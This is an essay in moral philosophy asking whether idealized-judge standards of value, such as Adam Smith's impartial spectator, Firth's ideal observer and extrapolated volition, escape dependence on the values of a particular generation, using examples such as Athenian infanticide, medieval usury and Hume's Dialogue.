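# Ideal Observers and Extrapolated Values as Standards That Belong to No Generation

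## What it means for a standard of value to belong to a generation

A standard of value determines which outcomes are better and which are worse. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about where such a standard could come from. One family of answers holds that the good is what someone would favour if they knew more, had reflected for longer and had no personal stake in the matter. Adam Smith's impartial spectator, Roderick Firth's ideal observer and Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition are all broadly of this kind. The idea is particularly useful for thinking about the very long run, because the values of ordinary people change over that time.

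Suppose that a civilization exists five thousand years from now. Its members are healthy and peaceful. They regard privacy as a kind of theft, care no more for their own children than for anyone else's, and spend most of their effort on a ceremony that would seem pointless to everyone alive today. Most people now would call this a sad end to history. The members of that civilization would feel much the same about the twenty-first century, with its locked doors and inheritances. We could judge the future by our present values, but that standard looks arbitrary. Someone in 1300 who judged by the values of that time would have reached a different answer, and there is no obvious reason to think that people today, rather than those of some other century, have the right values.

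A standard is *dated* if its content depends on the values of people living at a particular time. Today's opinions are the clearest example. Those who appeal to an improved judge hope that the improvements will remove this dependence.

### Change that nobody chooses

Value drift is change in a population's values over generations, whether by argument, custom, chance or selection. Drift caused only by argument would be less worrying, because later people would have heard better reasons. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith examines a bleaker account from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson holds that human values have changed dramatically, mainly through competition, accident and economic and technological change, and that people ten generations from now will have very different values without having done any more philosophy.

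Selection among groups is the hardest of these causes for the people living through it to notice, because none of them has to change their convictions. Suppose that one person in a hundred belongs to a community that holds some value A, that all other communities lack it, and that children always keep the values they grew up with. Suppose too that the communities with A grow by a factor 10 per cent larger than the others in each generation, perhaps because A leads people to save more or have larger families. The ratio of A-holders to everyone else starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After 48 generations, or roughly 1,200 years, the two sides are about equal. After another 48, A-holders make up 99 people in every hundred, though nobody has changed their mind or judged A to be correct. The result would be the same whether A was admirable or dreadful.

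In Conversations with Tyler's *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Henrich argued that belief in supernatural agents who demand certain conduct and punish people helped societies cooperate in larger groups. The interviewer, Tyler Cowen, remarked that such beliefs can spread without selection among groups, though such selection may be part of the story. Neither explanation of the belief's success requires the gods to exist.

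How much of moral history went this way is open to dispute. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be, on reflection, by the present. But even some drift of this kind raises the problem.

To judge how values have changed since the ancient Greeks, it is better to ask whether the Greeks would be glad of the change on reflection than whether later people are glad of it. Hanson asks whether people today aren't glad that the Greeks did not make the future more Greek. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. Beings devoted to maximizing suffering would also be glad of the process that gave them theirs. Aristotle defended slavery, but if a good explanation would have brought him to see that slavery is wrong, then by preserving it forever he would have made a mistake by his own standards. Asking what the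 Greeks would think on reflection replaces the opinions Aristotle had with the opinions he would have had after some improvement, and every theory of the improved judge begins with that replacement.

### From a mistaken want to a general form

In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin, so he wants to mix its contents with tonic and drink the mixture. Williams found it very odd to think that the man has a reason to drink it. If someone told him the truth, he would no longer want what is in the bottle. This change counts as a correction because he would still want gin and would thank whoever told him. Williams also allowed for subtler corrections, since a person may want something only because he has never imagined concretely what it would be like, and may lose the desire once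 he does.

*Idealization* is the general name for a process that takes a judge's actual attitudes and improves them, for example by adding knowledge, time to reflect, impartiality or consistency. In symbols:

V = I(S)

S stands for the starting values (attitudes and dispositions), I for the procedure applied to them, and V for the resulting standard. The people whose attitudes make up S are the starting population, which could be one man at a bar or everybody alive. Williams also used S, for an agent's "subjective motivational set", in which he included dispositions of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and projects as well as desires. In the bar example, S contains a want for gin and a want for what is in the bottle. I adds one fact, and V keeps the first want and drops the second.

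Philosophers can accept this equation and still disagree about what it means. Carlsmith's earlier essay *On the limits of idealized values* defines "idealizing subjectivism" as the view that something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after idealization. Without the "because", a moral realist, who holds that some moral truths stand whatever anyone thinks or would think after reflection, could accept the equation too. On the realist's reading, the improved judge detects those truths, V is right when it matches them, and the judge's century is a possible source of error. The subjectivist thinks V makes things good in the first place, so if V depends on the judge's century, what is good depends on it too.

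### Where the date gets in

David Lewis (1999) stated this kind of theory in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989. He proposed that something of a suitable kind is a value exactly when "we" would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He then asked, among other things, who "we" are, which conditions are ideal, and what modal status the equivalence has. The last question bears on whether different things would have been values if people's dispositions had been different. These three questions correspond roughly to three places where a date can enter: the starting values, the procedure and the meaning of "good".

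A standard could most obviously belong to a generation through its starting values, because somebody has to supply them, and that person lives at a particular time. Williams discusses another case, taken from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insists that there is a reason for him to join the army. Owen hates everything about military life, and sound deliberation from his S would not lead him to enlist. Williams thought it very plausible that the family's claim is false, along with every other claim of its type, because deliberation has to begin from some motive the person already has. If so, idealizing the grandfather and idealizing the grandson could yield two different standards without an error in either. Williams's opponents hold that a person who deliberated correctly would reach the missing motive whatever motives he began with,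 so S matters much less on their view.

A generation's outlook is harder to notice in the idealizing procedure than in the starting values. The procedure looks neutral in the gin case, since nobody wants to drink petrol. *On the limits of idealized values* lists eight everyday cases and counts only one as equally straightforward. In that case, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a robot with no feelings. The others call for a choice. Denny already knows that the price of a grand piano would save several lives, and he would give up the piano if he pictured those lives more vividly. Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes that she didn't want it. Treating vivid picturing as an improvement in Denny, or letting Harriet's second wish override her first, requires preferring some states of mind to others, and such preferences have a history. Philosophers tend to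 trust judgments that people make when calm, and the essay questions this preference. A society with a strong code of honour might say that a man sees an insult most clearly while he is angry. An idealization can therefore reflect the outlook of a particular century in what it counts as an improvement, even if its starting values contain nothing peculiar to that century.

A standard can also belong to a generation through the meaning of the word "good". Suppose that "good" means whatever people of the speaker's own time would favour after idealization. Then the word may mean something different in five thousand years, and the two civilizations can condemn each other and both speak truly. Dasgupta (2025) gives an example from football in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*. Simplifying a little, an attacker today is offside if she is closer to the goal than the second-last opponent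 when a teammate passes to her. The rules of 1866 used the third-last opponent. An attacker with exactly two opponents between her and the goal is onside now and would have been offside then. Whether she is offside under a given rule depends only on where the players stand, so in one sense the call is entirely objective. But today's rule is the right one for the referee to apply only because it suits today's players and makes a game that people enjoy. Likewise, a verdict on a distant future could follow strictly from the meaning of "good" even if that meaning reflected the people who fixed it.

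One response is to tie words like "good" to the idealized values of people as they actually are now. Later changes in values then cannot turn a bad future into a good one, but the standard favours one generation. Letting the meaning change with the words' users avoids this favouritism, but it makes each civilization's idealized values the measure of its own success. Lewis conceded that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, though it does not quite imply this. *On the limits of idealized values* treats such adjustments of wording as leaving the basic picture much the same, and that seems right. A rule about usage can settle which sentences are true for which speakers without giving anyone a reason to let one generation's usage govern the rest. The comparison with football's changing rules also has a limit.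 Nobody thinks that the players of 1866 were wrong about offside, but most people think that defenders of slavery were wrong about what is good, and were not just following older rules.

### Three meanings of "time-neutral"

Someone who dislikes dated standards may ask for a time-neutral one. "Time-neutral" can refer to at least three different properties, so this report introduces a separate label for each.

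*Equal concern across times* means giving the same weight to a good or harm whenever it occurs. This definition leaves open what counts as a good. If a history contains goods of sizes u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on at successive dates, a standard that adds them with equal weights has this property.

A standard has an *undated source* if it takes its values from no population at any particular time.

An idealization gives the *same verdict from every era* if its output is the same whichever era's values it starts from. In the notation above, I(S₁₃₀₀) = I(S₂₀₂₆), and likewise for every other pair of eras.

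Medieval views on lending show that the first property can hold without the other two. In *On Usury*, written around 1269–71, Aquinas held that taking payment for a loan of money is unjust in itself. The fuller translation, *Aquinas on Usury*, gives the argument. Using wine consumes it, so anyone who sold wine and charged separately for its use would be selling the same thing twice. A tenant can live in a house and hand it back, so rent is lawful. Money is like wine because its proper use is to be spent. A lender who demands the full sum back and a fee for its use is therefore charging for something that does not exist.

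The Institute for Human Ecology's *A Thomistic Approach to Usury* explains that medieval writers used "usury" to mean a charge simply for the favour of lending, so the ban did not cover all profit from money. Aquinas let a lender bargain for compensation for a loss, and let a business partner take a share of the profits because the partner's own money remained at risk. He also insisted that the ban protected everyone, since every man should count as a neighbour and a brother, and he read Scripture's permission for the Jews to take usury from strangers as a concession to prevent something worse.

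A judge who shares these views could extend the brotherhood to every century. A borrower in the year 3000 would then matter to this judge exactly as much as a borrower in 1270. The judge would still condemn lending at interest in the year 3000 wherever the interest is a price for the loan itself. The judge would have equal concern for people in every century, but thirteenth-century values would determine which considerations count.

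Giving generations equal weight may itself be a value that belongs to a particular generation. Harrison and Craig (1998), in *Internal and external reasons*, an encyclopedia entry on Williams, contrast him with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick held that reason requires a person to regard all times as equal in value. Williams held that a person has reason to give the distant future as much importance as the near future only if he happens to have a certain prudential psychology. Both views concern prudence within a single life. Applied to generations, Williams's position would make equal concern one more attitude that a starting population might or might not have.

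A standard of value that comes from no particular generation may still not give every generation equal concern. Suppose moral realism is true and one of the moral truths is that people owe more to their own children than to remote descendants. That truth would not come from any generation, but it would still favour nearer generations over later ones.

A dated starting point can be harmless, and lending may again be an example. Joseph Rickaby, the Jesuit who published the translation in 1892, added notes arguing that the case against interest held for the thirteenth-century economy but fails in modern commerce. His reason was that where merchants are always looking for partners and can promise a fairly sure return, a lender gives up a real gain by lending elsewhere, and may charge for it. If Rickaby was right, only the facts had changed. Aquinas's starting values, combined with knowledge of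 modern capital markets, would then permit much of what a Victorian banker permitted. Those values would still belong to the thirteenth century, but that would make no difference on this question.

Aquinas's text does not settle whether, if fully informed, he would have let lenders charge for forgone profit. He expressly rejected such charges on the ground that nobody may sell what he does not yet have and may never get. Rickaby replied that Aquinas elsewhere admits exceptions to that principle. If a fully informed Aquinas would still have rejected the charges, then the verdict depends on the date of the values from which the extrapolation starts.

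Agreement between eras is reassuring to the extent that the procedure did not have the answer built into it. A procedure that discarded the contents of S and substituted a fixed list of virtues would return the same standard from every century. That standard would still depend on the date when someone drew up the list, but through I rather than S.

The first question is whether a standard can have an undated source, which requires checking for dates in its starting values, its procedure and the meaning of "good". If it can, the era of the person applying it can matter only by causing mistakes. If it cannot, the second question is whether the starting date changes the verdict, since a dated standard might still serve if other starting dates would have led to the same one.

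## Adam Smith's impartial spectator and the influence of custom

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith traced moral judgment to feeling and let an imagined onlooker, the impartial spectator, decide which feelings are proper. The spectator knows the relevant facts and has no personal stake in the matter, but he is only a modestly improved judge, since he is neither all-knowing nor free of passion. Smith devoted a whole part of the book to the influence of custom on moral feeling, so the spectator is a good first test of whether an improved judge can judge independently of the age that formed him.

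### How the spectator judges

For Smith, judgment begins with sympathy, by which he meant sharing any feeling of another person, pleasant or painful. Nobody has direct access to another's feelings, so the onlooker imagines being in that person's situation and notices what he feels. If this matches what the other person shows, he approves of the feeling as proper to the situation, and if it doesn't, he disapproves. Richardson (2021), in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, gives the example of a grown man who weeps in despair over spilled milk. An onlooker who imagines spilling the milk feels only slight annoyance, so the despair seems improper. To decide whether an action deserves reward or punishment, the onlooker must also imagine being one of the people it affected and notice whether he feels gratitude or resentment.

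Real onlookers often lack the facts or take sides. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* describes a child who enjoys his mother's praise for a drawing, but the pleasure fades because his brother drew it. Later, even her praise for his own work satisfies him less because she is his mother, and he wants the opinion of someone with no reason to be kind. Smith thought people naturally want to deserve praise as well as receive it, so they learn to imagine a bystander who knows the facts and has no connection with anyone involved.

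A person who judges himself has to be both the judge and the person on trial. "I divide myself, as it were, into two persons," Smith wrote in Part III of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. Suppose a merchant sells a ship without mentioning a leak. As the person on trial, he is relieved to have got a good price, but as the judge he looks at the sale as a stranger would, imagines the buyer's resentment and cannot share that relief.

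Smith held that a person who grew up in complete solitude could no more judge his own character than see his own face. Other people provide the mirror, because their looks and behaviour show whether they share his feelings. This comparison leaves open how much society contributes, since a mirror shows a face without shaping it. Children learn to count from other people, yet sums come out the same in every country. If society taught people only how to take up the impartial spectator's position, the spectator's verdicts might likewise be the same everywhere.

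But the spectator judges a situation by the feelings he has when he imagines it, and his upbringing has trained those feelings. Smith observed that people raised amid violence and falsehood keep some sense that such conduct is improper but lose all sense of its enormity. The wish for approval has a similar effect. Richardson reports an argument by the philosopher Gilbert Harman that people adjust their feelings to what others can share, so even an impartial spectator will lean towards conventional reactions. In the notation V = I(S), the starting values S include sentiments that a particular society has formed. The procedure I adds facts and removes personal interest, but neither change removes a bias that everyone in the society shares.

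The political theorist David Golemboski calls the spectator's dependence on the customs of his own society the problem of parochialism. *The impartiality of Smith's spectator* (Golemboski 2018) responds to Amartya Sen, who had recommended the spectator as a judge open to views from outside a society. Golemboski considers a slave in Virginia before the Civil War whose owner punishes him for refusing to work. A neighbour who cared nothing for either man's fortunes might well side with the owner, because he would take slavery for granted. An impartial judge ignores irrelevant considerations, but he has to decide which ones are irrelevant, and the neighbour learned how to do that from a society that kept slaves.

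### Hume's two rivers

David Hume, Smith's older friend, had already written about moral differences between ages in *A Dialogue*, which closes his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). In it, a traveller named Palamedes describes a country called Fourli, whose most admired citizen killed his own infant, helped to murder a friend who had once saved his life, and finally hanged himself to general applause. The narrator refuses to believe that such a place exists, until Palamedes reveals that he has been describing the Greeks and Romans under invented names. The narrator responds by describing modern France, with its fashionable adulteries and its duels, as an ancient Athenian would hear of it. Palamedes thanks him for supporting his argument. Custom and fashion seem to him to be the chief foundation of morals, since two such civilized peoples would each regard the other's best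 men with horror, and he asks how anyone could fix a standard.

The narrator answers by going back to first principles. "The Rhine flows north, the Rhone south; yet both spring from the same mountain," he says, and gravity moves them both. Only the slope of the ground differs. He argues that morals likewise have a common source, since people praise a quality only because it is useful or agreeable to the person who has it or to others. An Athenian father would say that he killed his child out of love, because the poverty it would inherit is a greater evil than a death it cannot dread. The ancients approved of assassinating tyrants, but they would have changed their minds if someone had clearly proved to them that the practice does more harm than good. Such a proof would correct them in the same way as telling Williams's thirsty man that the bottle contains petrol.

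Such corrections are no longer possible once the parties agree on the facts. Hume's narrator says the French have given up some of the pleasures of family life for those of society. He considers both ends good but hard to reconcile, and says nations sometimes lean too far towards one or the other. But "too far" implies a right balance, and the principle that people praise what is useful or agreeable does not determine what it is. Two ages could care about the same things, weigh them differently and disagree about adultery without either making a mistake. Hume himself accepted that customs bias the mind early towards one source of approval or another.

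Hume also made an exception for people who have left common life for religious superstition or philosophical enthusiasm. Palamedes ends by comparing Diogenes, who lived in proud independence of everyone, with Pascal, who cultivated humility and self-contempt. Both were widely admired in their own times. The narrator replies that an experiment that works in air may fail in a vacuum, and that nobody can answer for people who live so far from common life. This exception matters a great deal for the distant future, because a whole civilization might live that way for centuries, and Hume's method would then be of little use in judging it.

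In *Adam Smith, David Hume, and the Problem of Moral Relativism*, the political theorist Paul Sagar (2025) has a character called "Persistent Palamedes" raise a harder objection. A man grows up beside the Rhine, where people bathe their infants in the river, and discovers that people beside the Rhone drown theirs. Learning that the two rivers have the same source doesn't help him. He realizes that he would have approved of the drownings if he had been born beside the Rhone, and he wonders what entitles him to keep calling them wrong.

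Hume was willing to leave some disagreements about taste unresolved. His 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* appeals to practised, unprejudiced critics, but allows that two of them may still differ because of their temperaments or the times they live in. It is an early theory of improved judges that openly lets their verdicts depend partly on when they live. Sagar thinks that people can accept such a result when they disagree about Shakespeare's comedies and tragedies, but not when they disagree about infanticide.

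### What custom did at Athens

Smith could not use Hume's answer, because he denied that usefulness is the foundation of moral approval. Sagar reads Part V of Smith's book as a deliberate reply to *A Dialogue*, although Smith does not mention it there.

Part V starts with beauty, over which custom has almost unlimited power. Smith could find no reason except habit for putting a Doric capital on a pillar eight diameters high and an Ionic one on a pillar of nine. He thought moral sentiments are harder to change because they rest on the strongest passions of human nature. In his view, custom may leave them "somewhat warpt", but they "cannot be entirely perverted", and no custom will reconcile people to the conduct of Nero.

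Most of the differences between ages and countries seemed to Smith mild, and often sensible. Where life is hard and dangerous, people admire self-command, while in safe and prosperous societies they admire humanity and forgive tears. The same manners could seem effeminate in Russia and rude at the French court. At worst, Smith thought, one virtue in such cases sometimes encroaches a little on another, as Dutch frugality perhaps does on generosity. These differences do not threaten a common standard, because the same values can support toughness in a famine and gentleness in a rich city, just as Rickaby thought Aquinas's values could rule out interest in one economy and permit it in another.

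Almost all the Greek states, including Athens, allowed infanticide, letting parents abandon newborns to hunger or wild animals. Smith supposed that the practice began in extreme want, when a parent often could not feed both himself and a child. He thought that someone who threw down an infant slowing his escape from an irresistible enemy "would surely be excusable", because otherwise both would die. In his view, the later Athenians had no such excuse, since they abandoned infants when raising them was inconvenient. By then the custom was so old that they could not see how terrible it was. Even the philosophers defended it, with what Smith called "far-fetched considerations of public utility". He reported that Aristotle wanted magistrates to encourage the practice in many cases, and that the humane Plato nowhere condemned it.

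Smith's example of infanticide is a problem for anyone who hopes that reflection will free a judge from the customs of his time. Plato and Aristotle had learning, leisure and unusual skill in argument, which are much of what an idealized judge is usually supposed to have. According to Smith, they used these advantages to support the custom of abandoning infants. A defender of idealization can reply that they were still far from fully informed, or had never vividly imagined the infant's death. That may be true, but simple ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, since every Athenian parent knew what abandonment meant.

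Sagar reads Smith more hopefully. On his reading, infanticide already violated the Athenians' own moral standards, but habit kept them from noticing. A spectator with purely Athenian values could then have found the error by checking those values against one another. But a consistency check shows only that some value or belief must be revised, not which one. The spectator would have rejected infanticide only if the Athenians' concern for children mattered more to them, on reflection, than the beliefs about family and city that supported the custom, and Smith assumed that it did.

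Smith dealt with infanticide by separating the "general style" of a people's conduct from its "particular usages". Custom can badly corrupt particular usages, and Smith admitted that if it could lead people to accept infanticide, it could lead them to accept almost any practice, however gross. But he thought it could never corrupt the general style of conduct to the same degree.

### The argument from survival

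Smith gives his reason only briefly, in the last few lines of Part V, where he writes that "no society could subsist a moment" if people's usual conduct resembled the abandonment of infants. Sagar connects this with an earlier remark in the book that even robbers and murderers must abstain from robbing and murdering one another if they are to form a society. People can live together only if they mostly refrain from attacking and cheating each other. Every lasting society must have met this condition, so the general morals of these societies must overlap.

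The argument appeals to anyone looking for a source of moral standards that isn't tied to one period, because its premises are facts about human nature and group life rather than the opinions of any generation. Sagar thinks that Smith's references to "natural principles of right and wrong" need mean no more than this, so that Smith could use such language without being a moral realist.

The limit is very loose, however. A society must restrain violence among the people whose cooperation it depends on, but it can treat others atrociously if they are too weak to bring it down. Suppose each couple in a city has six children, and half of the children they keep die before adulthood. If every couple abandons one infant, an average of two and a half children per couple reach adulthood, and the population still grows. If every couple abandons two, an average of two reach adulthood, which is just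 enough to replace the parents. The city could keep this custom for as long as these birth and death rates lasted.

A society can also perish without having done anything wrong. A people who refused on principle to fight might be conquered within a generation, but that would not show they were mistaken. Smith's argument is about what can last, which need not be good. This difference matters again when societies compete in the far future. The argument also depends on people staying roughly as they are. If human nature changed enough over several thousand years, the conditions for living together would change too.

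Sagar calls Part V a candidate for the least successful part of Smith's book. Smith's case depends on the claim that nearly all the differences custom makes are minor, and the historical record counts against it. Sagar's counterexamples are female genital mutilation and the state persecution of homosexuals. Smith's first readers knew of others, including polygamy from the Old Testament and Athenian pederasty from Plato. Infanticide is also hard to isolate as a particular usage, because the Athenians' treatment of infants was closely connected to their beliefs about family, death and civic duty.

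Another of Sagar's arguments is weaker. Smith excused infanticide by parents in desperate conditions, and Sagar thinks this brings Smith close to admitting that it is wrong only in fortunate circumstances, so that moral principles depend on an accident of birth. But a standard can take account of people's circumstances without varying with their opinions. Someone in any century could pardon a starving parent who abandoned a child and blame a comfortable one. Smith also called the act pardonable and excusable, which falls short of calling it right.

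Sagar concludes that neither Hume nor Smith has a satisfactory answer to the relativist, and he advises readers who want one to start with late twentieth-century philosophers such as Williams. He is puzzled that Smith left Part V almost unchanged through six editions and thirty-one years. Perhaps Smith saw where his position led and preferred not to say so, though Sagar warns that such interpretations call for extreme caution.

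### Getting outside one's own society

Ben-Moshe is more optimistic because he thinks the spectator can develop in two stages. A "societal" spectator corrects misinformation and self-interest but may keep his society's prejudices. A "universal" spectator can judge those prejudices too. The textual evidence includes a passage that Smith added in the second edition and reworked in the sixth, where he describes the judge as a "man in general" and the representative of mankind. A slaveholder, for example, already accepts that when two slaveholders quarrel, neither man's interests count for more than the other's, but he mistakenly restricts this rule to people like himself. The universal spectator applies it to everyone an action affects.

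A slaveholder could move from one stage to the other through sympathy. He learns more about the people he has enslaved and imagines himself in their situation. His conscience then begins to take their interests into account, which makes it easier for him to imagine being one of them, with that person's outlook, rather than just himself in chains. Eventually he sees them as equals. The process can then begin again with another group.

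Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a pamphlet of 1788, Newton contradicted people who called Africans savages. He had lived among Africans, and had often slept safely in a house full of trade goods with only a mat for a door. He also asked how captives who had never seen the sea, and who feared that their captors meant to eat them, could be expected to submit quietly. Ben-Moshe grants that Newton's religious conversion may explain part of the change, and does not claim that Newton fully reached the universal standpoint.

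This reading gives the spectator a way to condemn slavery that Golemboski's Virginian neighbour lacks, but the step to "everybody" is difficult. Ben-Moshe regards a narrower limit as arbitrary, but a slaveholder would deny this and cite differences that he had learned to think important. If the procedure requires equal standing for everyone, then it contains a substantive value, and someone can ask when people came to hold it. Ben-Moshe answers that the procedure assumes only some commitment to impartiality, which even slaveholders have towards one another, and that its wider scope is achieved gradually. In that case, much depends on whom people happen to meet and on whether sympathy takes hold, and many men sailed on slave ships without becoming abolitionists.

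Ben-Moshe accepts that, even with a universal spectator, the ideal selves of people in different societies and eras may differ, because each keeps many local virtues. They all share certain constraints, such as the prohibitions on slavery and genocide. If he is right, the spectator gives the same verdict from every era on these matters but not on everything.

Golemboski doubts that Smith's own theory gets even this far, and considers how to repair it. One possibility is for the spectator to judge a society's practices by its own values. If people condemn abortion in the name of human dignity, for instance, a critic could challenge them about capital punishment on the same ground. This does not help when the values themselves are unjust. Smith also called the spectator a "demigod within the breast", which might suggest divine guidance, but a person who could consult God would not need a spectator.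 Golemboski proposes that a person with a mature conscience should study several moral outlooks, including those of other times, and use them to examine the conventions they grew up with.

Thunder (2020), in *Moral Parochialism and the Limits of Impartiality*, replies that this works only for someone who can already judge soundly. A person who has absorbed both racist and egalitarian standards still has to know which should correct the other. Richardson thinks Smith's theory needs no amendment, because people keep forming their idea of the spectator throughout their lives. When they meet outsiders, they want the outsiders' approval too, which gives them a reason to reconsider. But an Athenian who had learned abroad to abhor the abandonment of infants might, from the same desire, come to tolerate it again after a few years at home. Contact tends to bring two standards closer together, whichever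 was better, and Richardson concedes that it does not guarantee improvement.

The spectator is therefore a good remedy for a person's own stake in a dispute. Correcting a prejudice that a whole society shares takes someone who does not share it, who can be a contemporary, like the Africans Newton lived among. A prejudice common to an entire era is harder to correct, because that takes the outlook of another age or a principle that does not depend on any age. Ben-Moshe could reply that its victims are always there to sympathize with, but infanticide continued in Athens even though the infants were there and Smith thought an infant's helplessness would move even an enemy. The only other ages people can consult are earlier ones. A reader today can be startled by what Aristotle took for granted but cannot read the moralists of the year 7000, just as Aristotle could not read Smith.

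## Firth's ideal observer and the requirement that it be normal

A society's customs can still shape what Smith's spectator feels. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth described a far more powerful judge in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. Firth's observer knows every fact about every century and is attached to none of them, so it looks like a better candidate for a judge that no era has formed.

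Firth wanted to state what moral claims mean. On his analysis, which Ben-Moshe quotes, calling an act right amounts to claiming that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. No such observer has to exist, because the claim is about how one would react, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The reaction must be a felt response, since defining "right" in terms of a belief that the act is right would be circular. The claim covers every possible ideal observer, so it is false if even one would react differently.

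Firth called this analysis absolutist. Campbell explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018) that this means it does not depend on egocentric terms, words like "I" or "now" whose meaning varies with the speaker. If someone in 1300 and someone in the year 7000 disagree about whether lending at interest is right, they disagree about how the same observers would react. If "right" meant "approved of by people now", each would be talking about people of their own time, and they would not really be disagreeing. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory because it allows for real disagreement of this kind.

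### The six characteristics

Firth built his list from the reasons people ordinarily give for distrusting a moral judge. People distrust a judge who doesn't know the facts, so an ideal observer is *omniscient* about everything non-moral. It knows what was in a medieval loan contract, what became of the borrower and what every alternative would have led to. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006) quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt, who listed among the merits of Firth's theory that it can explain what makes a fact relevant. A fact is relevant if it affects how the observer reacts, so nobody has to sort the facts beforehand. The Virginian neighbour in Golemboski's example had learned from a slave-owning society which facts to ignore, and an ideal observer escapes that influence because it ignores none.

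The observer's omniscience excludes moral facts because the theory would otherwise be circular. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, points out that the theory has to be more informative than the claim that an act is right if a being who knows all the moral facts would approve of it. Such a being would only report what something else had made right. The observer may know that a lender charged 10 per cent and that the borrower lost his farm, but its reaction has to determine whether the charge was unjust.

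Knowing a fact is different from having it vividly in mind, so the observer is also *omnipercipient*. It imagines all the facts, and the consequences of every possible act, as clearly as if it were perceiving them all at once. Firth mentioned the suggestion that people treat strangers worse than brothers largely because they imagine a stranger's joys and sorrows less vividly. What the observer knows and imagines does not depend on when it lives. It imagines the infant abandoned at Athens, the debtor of 1270 and a worshipper in the year 7000 equally vividly, and the facts about them are the same for anyone who knows them.

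A *disinterested* observer, in Firth's sense, has no interests directed at a particular person or thing as such. A judge who wants the prize to go to the best runner can be disinterested, but one who wants it to go to Anna is not. A *dispassionate* observer likewise has no emotions directed at particular people or things as such, which excludes jealousy, self-love and personal hatred. Both requirements rule out loyalty to one's own generation, because a generation is a particular group of people. But they allow a general liking for the things a generation happened to like. An observer could be indifferent between the twenty-first century and the seventy-first and still prefer societies with privacy and close families, wherever they occur.

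An ideal observer is *consistent* in that it always reacts to the same act in the same way. This excludes a judge who is severe before lunch and lenient afterwards, but a judge with thirteenth-century feelings could meet the requirement as long as those feelings never changed.

These five characteristics don't tie the observer to any date, but they don't give it any reactions either. Complete and vivid knowledge of a famine would move most people to pity, delight a sadist, and leave some other possible minds unmoved. Firth's last characteristic, that the observer is *normal* in all other respects, supplies the missing dispositions. In the notation V = I(S), the first five characteristics belong to I, and S enters through the word "normal".

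Firth relied heavily on the word "normal". He left love and compassion off his list of the observer's traits, and in a passage that Campbell quotes he wrote that their value to a judge "seems to lie in the qualities of knowledge and disinterestedness". This is plausible for people with ordinary sympathies, who tend to care about suffering once they see it clearly and have nothing to gain from it. It isn't true of a sadist, whose cruelty may be general rather than aimed at a particular victim. Only the requirement of normality excludes such an observer.

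### Normal for whom

Firth doubted that anyone could define the limits of normality by listing traits, because an odd trait may belong to a personality that is normal as a whole. A bigger problem than this vagueness is that a trait is normal only relative to some population, and the theorist has to choose which one.

If the population is people today, the analysis is no longer absolutist in Firth's sense, because "today" is an egocentric term. Firth could have fixed this by naming a year. "Normal for human beings in 1952" means the same thing to every speaker in every century, so the analysis would be absolutist, but it would also be tied to 1952.

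If "normal" means healthy or free from defects, rather than typical of a population, somebody has to decide what counts as a defect. In 1952, the year Firth's article appeared, the first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic" personality disturbance. The Association voted to remove homosexuality from its list of disorders in 1973. An ideal observer who was mentally healthy by the standards of 1952 might therefore have reacted differently to many people's lives than one who was mentally healthy by the standards of 1973.

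Taking the norm from human beings of all times would not explicitly favour any generation, but if "normal" means what is most common, the norm depends on how many people live in each era. Suppose that 100 billion people have loved their own children more than other people's, and that 400 billion later people do not. The preference would then be abnormal, although almost everyone alive today has it. A theorist could instead use only the dispositions that people of every era share, such as fear of death and some sympathy with pain. These would probably exclude the sadist, but they would leave many questions open. Hume's French and Athenians, for example, both valued family life and society but differed over how much of one to give up for the other.

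The widest choice is to count any possible mind that has the other five characteristics, so that no population supplies the standard. But under Firth's formula, an act is right or wrong only if every ideal observer would react to it alike. Some possible minds enjoy suffering and others care only about symmetry, so hardly any act would be right or wrong. Taliaferro (1988), in *The Environmental Ethics of the Ideal Observer*, describes the theory as "not homocentric". That seems correct about whose experiences the observer takes in, since it can perceive an animal's pain as vividly as a human being's, but how it reacts to them still depends on the kind of mind it has.

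### Brandt's objection

Brandt admired Firth's theory. He thought it explained how people can agree about the facts and still disagree about ethics, and why their moral opinions can be mistaken. But in 1955 he objected that equally ideal observers might not agree. Two of them could have all the characteristics Firth required but different histories, which could make them react differently to the same act.

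Brandt's fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona gave him a possible example. Hopi children tied strings to captured birds and often played with them so roughly that the birds died, and the adults did not object. Brandt could find no belief about whether birds feel pain that would explain the difference between this attitude and his own. If no such belief existed, a Hopi and a New Englander, both normal by any reasonable test, might each gain complete knowledge, lose every personal attachment and still feel differently about the birds, because they had learned different attitudes as children.

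Omnipercipience, though, would change an observer so much that the indifference might not last. Someone who perceives the bird's pain as if it were present may not stay indifferent to it if they became indifferent by seeing birds only from the outside. This depends largely on how far upbringing works through ignorance and weak imagination, which Firth's characteristics remove, and how far it sets the strength of the feelings themselves, which they do not remove. We cannot test this on omniscient beings. Taliaferro has argued that there is no reason to suppose that ideal observers would disagree. But Firth's formula is true of an act only if they all agree about it, so his theory needs a positive reason to expect agreement.

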